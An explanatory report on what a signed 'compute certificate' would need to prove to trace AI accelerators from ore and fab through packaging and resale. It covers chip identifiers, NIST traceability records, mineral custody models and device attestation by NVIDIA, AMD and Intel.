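# What a Compute Certificate Must Prove to Trace the Materials and Energy Behind AI Hardware

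## Compute certificates and the route from ore to data centre

A compute certificate is a signed digital statement that identifies a piece of AI hardware, who made it and held it, and what materials and energy went into making and running it. The term is a working label with no published standard behind it, and existing schemes supply only parts of the information. Chipmakers keep production records, auditors visit metal refiners, and electricity registries issue certificates for renewable power, but these records sit in separate systems and mostly cover different things, such as a wafer lot, a smelter or a megawatt-hour. A compute certificate would attach them to one accelerator, the specialised processor that companies use to train and run AI models. It is an open question what the certificate would have to contain before a buyer, an auditor or a customs officer could rely on it.

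A workload certificate is a separate document, a signed statement about what a chip computed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that could report how much computing a training run used, on what data and with what techniques, without revealing the developer's secrets. A regulator could use such a report to check a developer's account of a model, but not to find out where the chip's tantalum was mined. A chip can report its workload accurately even if it was smuggled, or run a forbidden job despite having valid papers. O'Gara and colleagues also discuss chips that report their own location, which would help trace the hardware because location is evidence about who holds it.

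### Hashes, signatures and certificate authorities

Any such certificate relies mainly on three cryptographic tools. The simplest is the hash, a short string of fixed length that a program computes from a file of any size. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a one-line note or a ten-year production log into 64 characters. Changing a single digit in the log produces a completely different hash, and the function is designed so that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. A smelter that publishes the hash of its purchase ledger today therefore cannot rewrite the ledger next year without the change being detectable.

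A competitor can sometimes recover data from its published hash by guessing. If the entry is the name of one smelter out of a few hundred, the competitor can hash every name on the list and look for a match. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the entry before hashing. The result is a commitment, a short published value that fixes the data without revealing it until the owner chooses to disclose both the entry and the random number.

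A digital signature ties a text to a signer. The signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The signer computes a signature from the secret key and the text's hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this text. The check does not show that the text is true. If a clerk at the smelter enters the wrong mine, the signature on that entry still verifies. Most of the difficulty in tracing hardware is in establishing that the signed statements are true.

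A fraudster can publish a public key under a smelter's name. To prevent this, a certificate authority checks who controls a key and then signs a statement binding the key to a name. Web browsers rely on the same arrangement to check that a site belongs to a particular bank. The issuer of a compute certificate, perhaps the chip's designer, signs it and answers for its content. The verifier, perhaps a cloud company taking delivery, checks the certificate and decides whether to rely on it. The verifier has to decide in advance which authorities to trust, because cryptography can't establish that an authority is trustworthy. A chip that holds its own secret key can also provide an attestation, which is a fresh signed message showing the device's identity and state.

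### From ore to accelerator

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the trade body of the US chip industry, says chip fabrication uses as many as 300 inputs, including raw wafers, specialty chemicals and bulk gases. More than 50 classes of equipment process these inputs, and a chip can cross up to seven international borders. The association gave these figures in comments urging the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to keep a proposed traceability framework light and voluntary, so it had reason to stress complexity. Still, following a single accelerator supports the general picture.

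The route from ore to data centre starts at several mines, which supply copper for wiring, tin for solder, tantalum for capacitors, tungsten for the contacts on the chip, and quartz for the silicon. Smelters turn ore concentrate from many mines into metal, and once a refiner has melted two lots together, nobody can separate them again. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The Role of Traceability in Critical Mineral Supply Chains* (2025), describes smelters and refiners as points where information about origin may be merged or obscured. It also notes that a small number of them handle most of the material, which makes them the practical place for an audit. NVIDIA, which designs most of the world's AI accelerators, says in its *Sustainability Report Fiscal Year 2026* that it reviews data on smelters from programmes that run independent audits.

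Silicon takes a separate path. Producers refine quartz into very pure silicon, grow it into a single crystal and saw the crystal into wafers. At the fabrication plant, or fab, each wafer goes through hundreds of steps that form a grid of circuits on it. A saw later cuts the wafer into dies, and the unit of record changes from a batch of wafers to an individual die. Many of the chemicals and gases that a fab consumes never end up in the chip, so an issuer has to state whether a certificate covers the materials in the chip or the materials used to make it.

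The company whose name is on the product often does none of this work. NVIDIA buys wafers from foundries such as TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea, and memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. Contractors including Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, test and package its final products. When NVIDIA signs a statement about how a fab made a die, it is passing on what a supplier told it.

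The memory has its own production history. Its makers stack several memory dies into high-bandwidth memory. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) explains that this memory has to sit close to the processor because the two exchange data so quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip supply, models an AI chip as drawing on logic wafers, packaging wafers and high-bandwidth memory, each with its own manufacturing lag. A finished accelerator therefore has no single date of manufacture, and matching its production to a given month's electricity requires at least three dates.

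In advanced packaging, the packager mounts compute dies and memory stacks on an interposer, a thin layer of wiring that connects them, and seals them into one package. Each part has its own records up to this point, so the package's certificate needs to refer to the records of every part inside. Advanced packaging is also concentrated in very few firms. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, puts TSMC's share of advanced packaging at roughly 90 percent and Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic fabrication at 92 percent. This concentration makes tracing easier to introduce, because very few firms would need to start issuing records for most of the world's accelerators to have them. It also makes those records harder to check, because a verifier who doubts one firm's records has almost no other firm to ask.

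Packaging also complicates claims about country of origin. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* reports that TSMC's Arizona plant makes wafers for NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators in volume, but that every Blackwell die made there still goes to Taiwan for packaging. "Made in America" therefore accurately describes only the die.

Server makers then mount the packaged modules on boards and the boards in racks. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) follow the industry from chip design to cloud services and call server assembly "much more difficult to trace" than the earlier steps, because a rack contains thousands of cheaper components for networking, power and cooling. The accelerator accounts for most of the rack's cost, but the copper and steel are mostly in other components, so a certificate for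 the chip alone leaves out much of the metal bought for a data centre.

A chip is easiest to lose track of during resale, when only its holder and location change. NVIDIA sells to distributors and server makers as well as to final users. In its annual filing for fiscal 2026, the company estimates that end customers based in the United States and Europe accounted for 76 percent of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan. The invoice is therefore a poor guide to the chip's destination, and NVIDIA's reliance on an estimate suggests that even the seller works this out after the sale. Once the accelerator is switched on in a data centre, its material history is largely complete, but the electricity it uses adds to its energy history for as long as it runs.

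### What survives mixing: the custody models

Whenever material merges or splits along this route, someone has to decide what a seller may still claim about it. The international standard *Chain of custody* (ISO 22095:2020) sets out general models for this, four of which matter most for hardware. The models differ in how far the material with the claimed property is physically present in what the customer receives.

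Under the identity preserved model, material from a single identifiable source is kept physically separate from all other material throughout the supply chain (Accountability Framework, *Identity preserved*, 2022). Suppose a refiner cleans out its furnace, processes tantalum ore from one mine and ships the powder in sealed drums. A capacitor maker that keeps those drums separate can name the mine its tantalum came from.

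The segregated model allows mixing only among sources that have the required property. If the refiner combines ore from three audited mines and keeps unaudited ore out, the capacitor maker can truthfully claim that all the tantalum came from audited mines, but it can no longer say which one.

Mass balance allows certified and other material to mix, as long as the certified output does not exceed what the certified input allows. For example, a smelter that receives ore containing 40 tonnes of certified tin and 60 tonnes of other tin, and loses 5 percent in processing, produces 95 tonnes and may sell 38 of them as certified. If the melt mixed evenly, those 38 tonnes contain only about 15 tonnes of tin from the certified mines, and the rest of the certified tin was sold as uncertified. The accounts balance, but no one can tell which mine supplied the tin in a given solder joint. The IEA distinguishes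 balances at the level of a batch, a site or a corporate group, and the wider the boundary, the less a claim shows about any particular ingot.

Book and claim requires no physical link between the certified product and the buyer who claims it. For example, a wind farm generates 1,000 megawatt-hours, sells the power to its neighbours and sells 1,000 certificates to a fab elsewhere. The fab runs on ordinary grid power, retires the certificates so that nobody can use them again, and claims the wind power as its own. Electricity from a shared grid is the standard case. ISO's *Chain of custody* (2026), the new part of the standard on book and claim, uses it as an example of a product that suppliers can hardly keep separate.

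IEA counts these four models in the ISO standard, while BSI (2020), the British standards body, lists five in order of strength, with controlled blending (mixing under carefully defined and uniform rules) between segregation and mass balance. *Critical Minerals Traceability for Energy and Economic Security* (Gagnon, Hegarty and Raboca) reports on a survey of 82 companies in mineral supply chains in late 2025. About 40 percent used mass balance, the most common choice, and 28 percent used identity preservation. The respondents volunteered and may not represent the industry, but the paper attributes the use of mass balance to the structure of the supply chain, in which companies in the middle constantly blend material. A certificate that names a mine without naming the custody model is therefore likely to suggest more than the issuer knows. Even a well-run custody system does not show that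 a mine was safe or a power plant clean, and BSI explicitly warns that ISO 22095 cannot, on its own, support claims about a company's products.

### The search for a minimum

A complete record of everything above would be enormous, and much of it would be secret because chip companies keep their supplier lists confidential. The industry has therefore started to ask how small a record would be enough. At NIST's *Trust and Provenance in the Semiconductor Supply Chain Workshop* in April 2025, chip companies made traceability their top goal for both the short and the long term. NIST's *Semiconductor Traceability and Provenance Workshop* in January 2026 brought in large customers. According to the summary in *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026), speakers there from Google and Microsoft said that cloud providers must verify that their hardware is authentic and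 cannot do so alone.

*Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST*, a later NIST presentation by Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi, lists the goals that came out of the January meeting. Cloud and chip companies wanted to agree within six months on "a minimum set of traceability attributes" that would allow automated audits. The goals also included a trial of that data model within a year of the meeting, with an estimate of the added cost. The group of government and chip-industry participants set out to find the "minimal amount of data necessary for customers to determine trust".

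A record could meet one of these two goals and fail the other. Software can confirm that every field is present, every signature valid and every date in order, and the customer may still have no good reason to believe the entry for the smelter. The listed goals also don't mention raw materials or energy, although NIST's questions for the April 2025 workshop had included the sourcing of raw materials. Minerals policy already has a minimum of sorts. The IEA considers a product traceable only if someone can establish its origin, geographical path, chain of custody and physical evolution, and it treats emissions data as optional.

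Lightman and colleagues report that workshop participants broadly agreed the problem is too large for any one company, but had little interest in replacing internal systems and did not agree on who should pay. Packages that combine dies from several vendors made the problem more urgent, because buyers have to judge a network of contributors. NIST planned to start work on a prototype in mid-2026 and hold another workshop on its progress, most probably in spring 2027. It had also promised a report on the findings of the January meeting, but the report does not appear to have come out by early December 2026.

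The minimum a certificate must prove depends on the claims it is meant to support, and for AI hardware there are four kinds. An identity claim identifies the chip and its maker. A custody claim lists the parties that have held the chip, in order, up to the present holder. A material-origin claim links stated inputs to a mine, smelter or country under a named custody model. An energy claim gives the amount and source of the electricity used to make the hardware, run it, or both.

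## The case for a chip identifier and a record of each handover

A certificate can support identity and custody claims with only a unique number for the chip and a linked record for each time a company made the chip, built it into something larger, shipped it, received it or installed it. Most of this data already exists, because chipmakers number their dies to track faults and warehouses log what they ship. The design also suits companies that would rather share a link than the data behind it.

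A certificate with only a chip identifier and a record of each handover makes the tantalum and electricity behind a chip easier to look up, even if it mentions neither. Once a verifier knows a die's wafer lot, plant and dates of manufacture, the fab can search its own systems for the chemicals it used on that lot and the power it drew in those weeks. Without those facts, nobody can attach a smelter audit or a renewable-power certificate to a particular accelerator. On this argument, every more detailed certificate depends on this basic one, so an industry that can't yet agree on who should pay ought to build the basic one first.

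### A number burned into the die

An electronic chip identifier, or ECID, is a number that the chipmaker writes into one-time fuses on the die. Blowing a fuse permanently changes one bit. The chipmaker does this at wafer test, when machines probe each die on the finished wafer to see which work. The die therefore carries its number before anyone cuts it from the wafer, packages it or ships it.

Lee Harrison of Siemens EDA, a maker of chip-design software, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Infusing Trust Into The Supply Chain* that the test program should assign an identity only to a die that has passed, because a bad one doesn't need it. Nitza Basoco of the test-equipment maker Teradyne adds that later analysis of the test data can still fail a die that passed. An auditor should therefore expect a fab's list of numbered dies to be somewhat longer than its list of dies sold.

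According to Naci Cankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, the ECID typically encodes the wafer lot, the wafer's number within the lot and the die's coordinates on the wafer. It might decode to lot K4217, wafer 13, column 21, row 8. No two dies come from the same spot on the same wafer, so each die from a fab has a unique identifier as long as the fab never reuses a lot number. An inspector reads the ECID through the test access port, four or five pins on the circuit board that engineers commonly call JTAG. This takes a standard adapter and does not require opening the package.

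Stacking dies makes their identifiers harder to read. Basoco gives the example of a device built from ten small dies, each with its own number, and says some of the numbers may be unreadable once the dies are stacked. The package gets its own identifier, but the packager has to record which dies went inside while it can still read their numbers.

Cankaya infers that all TSMC chips have such identifiers from the age of the standard, IEEE 1149.1-2013, and a fab's need to track yields, but has no statement from TSMC confirming it. The inference seems safe, since John Carulli of Advantest, another maker of test equipment, says testers already mark devices with ECIDs.

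SEMI, the chip industry's manufacturing association, has two standards on how companies use these numbers. One of them, T23 (SEMI, 2019), sets minimum requirements for a device identifier that stays usable from manufacture to the final system. It covers single chips and stacked multi-chip devices, and accepts either an ECID or a two-dimensional code printed on the package. Its stated purpose is to let suppliers and board makers discuss a specific device when they analyse its performance or failure. It is therefore written for cases where both sides want to find the fault, which is an easier setting than a customs dispute.

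Dave Huntley of PDF Solutions, which sells data software to chipmakers, explained the reasoning behind the standard in SEMI's *Single Device Traceability Task Force* before its release. A customer could cite the standard in a purchase order, check that each device has a readable number, and reject any that don't match the shipping papers. The number should reveal nothing about the device, not even its lot. An ECID usually doesn't meet this condition because it contains the lot number. A chipmaker could instead give customers an arbitrary serial number and keep the table that matches it to the ECID.

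Under Huntley's scheme, a company that finds a fault in a multi-chip module asks the packager for a report listing the identifiers of the dies inside, then takes those identifiers to the foundries. Each request depends on a business relationship and a non-disclosure agreement. A cloud company that bought its servers from a contractor may have no agreement with the packager or the foundry, in which case it could not trace the fault any further.

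The current version of the other standard, E142, defines the data that companies need to store and exchange maps of wafers, frames, strips and trays, which record the position of each die (SEMI, 2024). An identifier built from coordinates works only if everyone counts the same way. SEMI notes that the coordinates in wafer-test data often depend on the probing machine and its settings, while assembly tools use only the E142 system. If the prober numbers columns from the left and the map's columns are numbered from the right, the coordinates in the fuses will match the wrong die in the packager's records. In 2026, SEMI was still working on a supplement to translate between the two systems. An earlier SEMI update to E142 added a way to trace raw materials and some process variables to individual devices during packaging, so a packager can record which lot of solder went into a part.

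### One record for each event

NIST has designed a record format that could extend the trail across companies with no contract between them. *Supply Chain Traceability* (Pease, Wallace and colleagues, 2025), the second public draft of NIST's framework for manufacturing, describes one record per event and a way to link records that different companies hold. Each record has eleven fields, and the right-hand column below shows how a foundry might fill them in for one compute die.

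| Field | Contents | Example for a compute die |
|---|---|---|
| Record identifier | Unique number of the record | A long random code |
| Event occurrence timestamp | When the event happened | 15 March, 14:30 |
| Event recorded timestamp | When the record entered the repository | 15 March, 14:35 |
| Record type identifier | Which of the five event types it is | Make |
| Organization identifier | Company responsible | The foundry |
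| Organization subunit identifier | Plant or department | The Arizona fab |
| Tracked entity identifier | Unique number of the item | The die's ECID |
| Traceability links | References to earlier records | None |
| Tracked entity data type identifier | The agreed format of the data that follows | "Logic die, version 2" |
| Tracked entity data | Details, as pairs of names and values | Wafer lot, test result |
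| Supplemental data | References to outside documents | Test report, quality certificate |

The tracked entity identifier matters most because it is the only field that ties the record to an object. Pease and colleagues assume that each item has a unique identifier and that there is a reliable way to attach it, but they leave the choice of method to each industry. They keep one timestamp for when an event happened and another for when the company recorded it, because the recording may come much later. A long gap gives an auditor a reason to ask about the delay.

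A traceability link has three parts: the web address of the system that holds the earlier record, the parameters that system needs to find the record, and a hash of the full record. The parameters can include an "access hash", which works rather like a password and lets a buyer fetch the record without an account at the supplier. The record's hashes match only if both sides encode it identically, so the draft suggests storing the original bytes or fixing the encoding rules in advance.

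The draft defines five types of event:

- **Make** covers the creation of an item from inputs that have no records of their own, so it starts a chain.
- **Assemble** covers the combination of items that do have records, and links to the record of each one.
- **Ship** covers the transfer of an item to another place or another party, and links to the record of how the item came into being.
- **Receive** covers its arrival, and links to the matching ship record.
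- **Employ** covers installation in a working environment such as a data centre, and usually links to a receive or assemble record.

These five types cover the middle of an accelerator's route from ore to data centre much better than its two ends. The draft leaves to future work a "precursor" record for raw materials, such as silica for semiconductors, and a "transfer" record for resale or leasing after installation. It also leaves to future work a "split" record, which would cover cutting one wafer into many dies. Until that record exists, a foundry can start the chain at the die and enter the wafer lot as data.

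NIST published the final version, *Supply Chain Traceability Principles* by Pease, Wallace and colleagues, in September 2026. It keeps the cryptographic links between records and the principle that companies disclose only what is necessary, and it still requires no central repository. It presents the framework as a "practical, conceptual approach" with templates that each industry can tailor, so chip companies would have to agree on their own format before software could check it. A developer should take exact field names from the final text, not the draft. The accompanying software was still in final review when the report came out, according to NIST's *Finalized Manufacturing Supply Chain Traceability Meta-Framework*.

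### From a data centre back to the fab

Suppose a cloud company wants to know where one of its accelerators came from. The foundry made the compute die in Arizona and packaged it in Taiwan, and a contractor built the package into a server. The cloud company starts with its own employ record, which links to the record of the server's arrival. It fetches the arrival record, hashes it and checks the result against the hash in the link. If they match, it follows the next link to the contractor's ship record, and then to the server's assemble record.

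The assemble record has a link for every tracked part in the server. The cloud company picks the accelerator and follows its arrival at the contractor back to its departure from Taiwan and then to the assemble record for the package. From there one branch leads to each memory stack and another to the compute die. The die's branch has a receive record in Taiwan, a ship record in Arizona and finally the make record. Both plants belong to the same foundry, but the draft treats a move between locations as a shipment. The full path to the die runs through ten records:

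employ → receive → ship → assemble (server) → receive → ship → assemble (package) → receive → ship → make

The cloud company can then read the ECID from the accelerator in its rack and compare it with the ECID in the make record. The subunit fields show which plant carried out each step.

The links make later changes hard to hide. If the packager edits its assemble record to replace one die's number with another, the record's hash changes and no longer matches the one in the packager's own ship record. The packager can rewrite the ship record too, but the contractor's receive record contains a hash of the original ship record, and the packager can't edit the contractor's files. To hide the change, the packager would need help from the contractor and from everyone further down the chain whose records would also have to change.

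A hash does not identify who wrote a record. Pease and colleagues make digital signatures optional, but a compute certificate needs them because someone has to be accountable for its content. In Semiconductor Engineering, Tom Katsioulas of Archon Design Solutions describes a signed version of the chain. The fab signs a certificate for the wafer or die, the packager signs one that contains a hash of the fab's certificate, and the board maker and system maker do the same in turn.

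The cost would depend on the technology. Huntley told the magazine he had seen figures of at least $100,000 for each factory that hosts a blockchain node, a computer that keeps a copy of a shared ledger. The NIST framework does not require a blockchain, so companies could avoid that expense, but they would still have to upgrade their packaging plants, where several experts said tracing is less advanced than in the fabs. Melissa Grupen-Shemansky, SEMI's chief technology officer, said that no system yet follows a chip through its whole life under a globally unique number, and that companies disagree about whether such a system would be worth the risk.

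### A public commitment to the whole list

The linked records have a weak point at the start of the chain. If an employee smuggles a die out of the fab before it ships, no other company holds a hash of the die's make record, so the employee can delete that record without breaking any link.

To address this, Cankaya proposes that TSMC publish a cryptographic commitment to its complete list of chip identifiers, so that nobody could later remove or change an entry unnoticed. The article cites two cases from 2025 as reasons to hurry. In August, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of process secrets. Cankaya reasons that an insider who can photograph secret documents might also be able to edit a production database. In December, US authorities shut down a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million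 worth of NVIDIA chips to China. A commitment is also more credible if TSMC publishes it before a dispute arises, because nobody can then accuse the company of adjusting the list under pressure.

The commitment would be a Merkle tree, which condenses a list into one hash. For a list of four identifiers, A, B, C and D, the fab adds a random number to each and hashes the result, which gives four hashes. It joins the hashes for A and B and hashes the pair, then does the same for C and D. Finally, it joins those two results and hashes them to get the root, which changes if any identifier on the list changes.

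To prove that C is on the list, the fab discloses C and its random number, the hash for D, and the combined hash for A and B. The verifier computes the hash for C, combines it with the hash for D, combines the result with the hash for A and B, and checks that the final hash matches the published root. The other three identifiers stay secret. Without the random numbers, they would be easy to guess because lot, wafer and position follow a pattern.

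The proof grows slowly with the list, because each extra level of the tree doubles the number of identifiers it can hold but adds only one hash to the proof. A list of *n* identifiers needs a proof of log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up. For 10 million identifiers, that is 24 hashes, since 2²³ is about 8.4 million and 2²⁴ is about 16.8 million. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof takes 24 × 32 = 768 bytes, plus the identifier and its random number, while the hashes of all 10 million entries would take 320 megabytes. A list of 20 million would need a proof of 25 hashes, or 800 bytes.

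TSMC would publish a new root whenever it added a batch of chips, without disclosing the size of the batch. The root alone does not show that the new list still contains everything on the old one, so TSMC would also have to provide a short proof of that. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, already works this way. Cankaya cites it as a precedent, with more than 2.5 billion certificates logged since 2013. The comparison makes the proposal look somewhat easier for outsiders to check than it would be. Anyone can search the website logs for a certificate that should not exist, but TSMC's list would stay secret, and outsiders could confirm only the entries that TSMC chose to prove. Cankaya suggests that cleared inspectors could see the entries if necessary.

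The commitment would cost very little and would fix the list of chips TSMC recorded. As Cankaya acknowledges, it would not show where any of them went. That would require something like a national registry of chips and their holders.

### An unaltered record can still be false

Each hash in this design shows that a record has not changed since someone computed the hash. Pease and colleagues adopt NIST's definition of data integrity, that data "has not been altered in an unauthorized manner", and say the framework depends partly on the honesty of individual contributors. Elsewhere in the draft, they credit the same cryptographic checks with keeping data accurate, but this is true only if the data was accurate when someone entered it.

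Suppose a reseller records that it has installed 500 accelerators in its own data centre, then ships them elsewhere. The employ record has every field filled in, a valid signature and a correct link to the previous record. All ten records in the chain pass every check, even though the accelerators are not in the data centre.

A handover is harder to falsify because two companies each record it. A buyer who receives 400 chips has no reason to confirm receiving 500, so matching ship and receive records are evidence that the goods changed hands. Make and employ records each come from one company, so they lack this check. Matching records are unreliable when the two companies collude. The smuggling network of December 2025 used shell companies and falsified shipping documents, and a shell company can sign a receive record as easily as an invoice.

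Cankaya calls the possibility that TSMC's original list was false "somewhat contrived", because someone would have had to arrange for secret chips before governments took much interest in chips, and without any whistleblower noticing. That is a fair answer for a list of past production, since a fab had little reason to hide chips from its own records. It doesn't apply to materials and energy, because a trader selling ore from a banned mine has a reason to name a different mine in the very first record.

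## The case for hardware that proves its own identity

The records described so far identify an accelerator by a number, and anyone who can read the number can copy it. Suppose a reseller owns one accelerator with valid records and ten smuggled ones with none. The reseller prints the same serial number on all eleven and sells each with a copy of the same signed records. The hashes match, the signatures are valid, and a customer who compares the label with the records finds nothing wrong. Reading the identifier in the chip's fuses is a better check, because fuses are much harder to change than a label. But anyone with an adapter can read that identifier too, so a counterfeiter could build a device that returns the same one.

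A secret key closes this gap, because a chip can prove that it holds the key without revealing it. The customer sends the chip a random value, the chip signs it, and the customer checks the signature with the public key in the certificate. A counterfeiter who has recorded many of these exchanges still can't sign a new value. On this argument, a certificate has to name a key that only the device holds, because otherwise it could be used for any accelerator with the right label. The check also works over a network, so an auditor could test 10,000 accelerators in a distant data centre every week without anyone opening a rack.

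### Attestation step by step

This exchange is the core of attestation. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues set out a general model of it in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. They say its purpose is to let one end of a connection find out whether the other is "in an intended operating state". Attestation was therefore a tool for checking a device's current condition before anyone proposed using it to trace hardware.

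Each chip gets its secret at the factory. NVIDIA's H100 accelerator is made with a unique private key in its fuses, according to *Nvidia Hopper H100*, an explainer by the security-software company Edgeless Systems. Other chips hold a secret in their fuses and compute their keys from it. The key, together with the circuits and built-in software (firmware) that guard it, forms the device's root of trust, on which every later check depends. NVIDIA says it introduced a root of trust on the accelerator die itself with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

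The maker then certifies the matching public key. For the switch trays that connect servers, NVIDIA documents a four-level certificate chain. A root certificate signs an intermediate one, which signs certificates for manufacturing facilities, and those sign the certificates of individual devices. A verifier who trusts the root can check any device below it. The chain may also show which facility installed the key, though that facility may not be the plant that made the die.

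To check the device, a verifier sends it a fresh random value called a nonce. Without the nonce, a seller could record a genuine accelerator's signed message, sell the accelerator, and play the recording back to every later customer. A draft specification from the Open Compute Project, which develops shared designs for data-centre hardware, sets the nonce at 32 bytes. That allows 2²⁵⁶ values, so a verifier that picks at random will practically never repeat one, and an old recording will contain the wrong value.

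The IETF model allows two other ways to show freshness. The device can include the time from a synchronised clock, or it can include a value, called an "epoch ID", that a central source sends to all parties at intervals. Both save a round of messages, but a recorded message can be reused until the allowed time runs out or the next epoch begins.

A signed message from the day of manufacture shows only that the device held its private key on that day. A compute certificate should therefore carry the device's public key, and each verifier should send its own challenge when it needs to check that the device still holds the private key.

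The device signs the nonce together with measurements of its state, which are mostly hashes of its firmware and settings. For NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs), the measurements cover the firmware stored on the card, the fuses, and further firmware loaded by the driver (the program on the host computer that controls the GPU), according to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*. According to the same reply, attestation does not directly check the driver itself.

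The verifier now checks that the device's certificate leads up to the maker's root and that the maker has not revoked it. It also checks that the signature is valid and that the nonce is the one it sent. Lastly, it checks that the measurements match reference values, the hashes that approved firmware should produce. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* describes files, signed by NVIDIA, that contain these values, with one hash for each measurement.

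A legitimate repair can cause a mismatch. NVIDIA's diagnostics can repair certain Hopper GPUs by programming fuses to permanently disable a faulty memory channel. This changes the GPU's measurements, and NVIDIA warned customers that repaired GPUs failed attestation with older drivers, which did not recognise the change. A buyer with an old driver could have rejected genuine hardware. Anyone keeping a device's history would want a record of the repair, since it explains why the measurements differ from those taken at the factory.

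### Binding a list of parts to a machine

An accelerator's key identifies only the accelerator, but a server contains many other parts. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes standards for security hardware, designed the platform certificate to cover them. It is a signed statement that a particular machine contains a particular root of trust and set of components. It can list each component's manufacturer, model and serial number. The group published the latest version, 2.1, in January 2026, and says the component list supports recent calls for a hardware bill of materials, a structured list of a device's components and their suppliers.

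In many laptops and servers, the root of trust is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip with its own key. The platform certificate lists the machine's parts and names the certificate of the TPM's key as its "holder", which ties the list to the one machine with that TPM. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022) includes an example from an HP test laptop. The chipmaker Infineon certified the TPM's key, and HP signed the platform certificate, which lists a chassis made by HP. A verifier therefore has to trust Infineon for the key and HP for the list of parts.

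A machine's parts change after it leaves the factory. If a reseller adds memory, it can issue a "delta" certificate that records the change and refers to the original certificate. The Trusted Computing Group lets anyone issue a platform certificate and leaves each verifier to decide which issuers to trust. A verifier that accepts a reseller's delta certificate is therefore relying on the reseller to have recorded the change accurately.

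A platform certificate gives the machine an identity that is hard to copy, but only the TPM signs anything. For most other parts, software reads the serial number and compares it with the list, so a substitute memory module with a copied serial number would pass.

### What the NIST demonstration detected

Diamond and colleagues wrote their report for a NIST project that tested platform certificates on real equipment. Dell, HP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and Seagate supplied laptops, servers and hard drives. The team built the systems a customer would need to check a machine on arrival, add it to an inventory and keep checking it during use.

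For example, Dell's tool for checking a server verifies the signature on the factory certificate, then challenges a controller in the server to prove that it holds the matching private key. If either check fails, the tool stops. Otherwise it compares the parts in the server with the factory's list and reports any that are missing or swapped. The tool does all of this without an internet connection.

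The Seagate drives had their own keys, so identifying them did not depend on a readable serial number. Intel's software sent each drive a timestamp to sign as proof of identity. It then sent a random 16-byte value, which the drive signed together with hashes of its firmware. The team got the expected hashes directly from the project's partners, but an ordinary customer would need the manufacturer to publish them.

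The tests of component swaps were fairly modest, and neither involved replacing a physical part. On an Intel-based system, the team substituted the factory data of a different machine, and the check failed as it should. It also failed with the wrong platform certificate. To test the monitoring software for the Dell and HP laptops, the team changed the virtual hardware of a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and the system detected the change. These tests show that the software can detect when two lists differ, but not that it would catch a forger who had copied a genuine part's serial number.

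In other tests, an HP laptop locked itself when someone removed its cover, and stayed locked until an administrator released it. A scanner detected updates to the laptops' firmware, which is useful because an attacker's change would also look like an update.

Diamond and colleagues' project excluded changes to the operating system and any protection that a customer cannot verify electronically. The second exclusion rules out nearly all evidence about a mine or a power plant. They say the analysis was neither a comprehensive test nor a "red-team exercise", in which testers try to defeat the system. The guide includes proof-of-concept software that nobody had yet turned into a product, and the equipment included no AI accelerators.

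In 2022, NIST named three technologies for future work: a way to give keys to parts too simple for a full root of trust, a protocol for secure exchanges with individual components, and signed reference values for firmware. All three have since reached AI hardware. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists several of the company's network cards and switches that can now attest to their own state using the protocol NIST identified. As a result, more of the parts around an accelerator can prove their identity with a key than could in 2022.

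### What Intel, AMD and NVIDIA certify today

The three companies' schemes certify different things, and their marketing tends to hide how different they are.

Intel's Transparent Supply Chain covers whole machines. The factory records each machine's parts, including the processor, memory, storage and add-in cards, and Intel's software compares this record with a scan at first boot. A platform certificate links the record to the machine's TPM. Diamond and colleagues say the laptop tool checks that the serial number of the TPM's key certificate matches the one in the platform certificate. They mention no fresh challenge at that step, and without one the check would be weaker than Dell's. Intel's web page quotes a Meta security engineer saying that the programme "negates a wide range of attacks", but this is a customer testimonial in an advertisement, with no test results to support it.

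AMD's device provenance service documents a chip's history. A customer scans a barcode or enters a serial number, and AMD returns a signed hardware bill of materials that lists the wafer lot, the wafer, the die's position on the wafer and the location of the fab. AMD advertises "cryptographically verifiable traceability information from design hand-off to finished silicon", which is a fair description of the signed document. But the service, as described, identifies the chip by its number rather than its key, so the reseller with eleven identical labels could obtain a genuine AMD document for each of them.

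NVIDIA's attestation covers the GPU's identity and present state. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 items in the current version of the detailed result, including whether the nonce matches, whether the certificates are valid, whether the measurements match the reference values, the GPU's model and unique identifier, and whether its debugging functions are on. None of the items records the wafer lot, the fab, the owner or any material. The list supports the claim that the GPU is genuine and running approved firmware, which is narrower than NVIDIA's slogan for the service, "Establish Absolute Trust in Your GPU Infrastructure".

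| Scheme | What it certifies | What links it to the device |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Transparent Supply Chain | Parts in the machine when it left the factory | Key certificate of the machine's TPM |
| AMD device provenance | Wafer lot, wafer, die position, fab location | Barcode or serial number |
| NVIDIA GPU attestation | Genuine GPU, model, firmware state | Secret key in the GPU |

A compute certificate would need both the origin data in AMD's service and the device key in NVIDIA's, since neither service has both. Joining them looks simple in principle. When the maker certifies a chip's key, it could write the public key into the chip's manufacturing record, next to the wafer lot and the fab. A customer would send the chip a challenge, check the signature with that public key, and know that the record belongs to the chip that signed. The maker would have to add the key while it still has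 the chip, since anyone who adds it later has to rely on a readable number to find the right record.

### From a workload back to the fab

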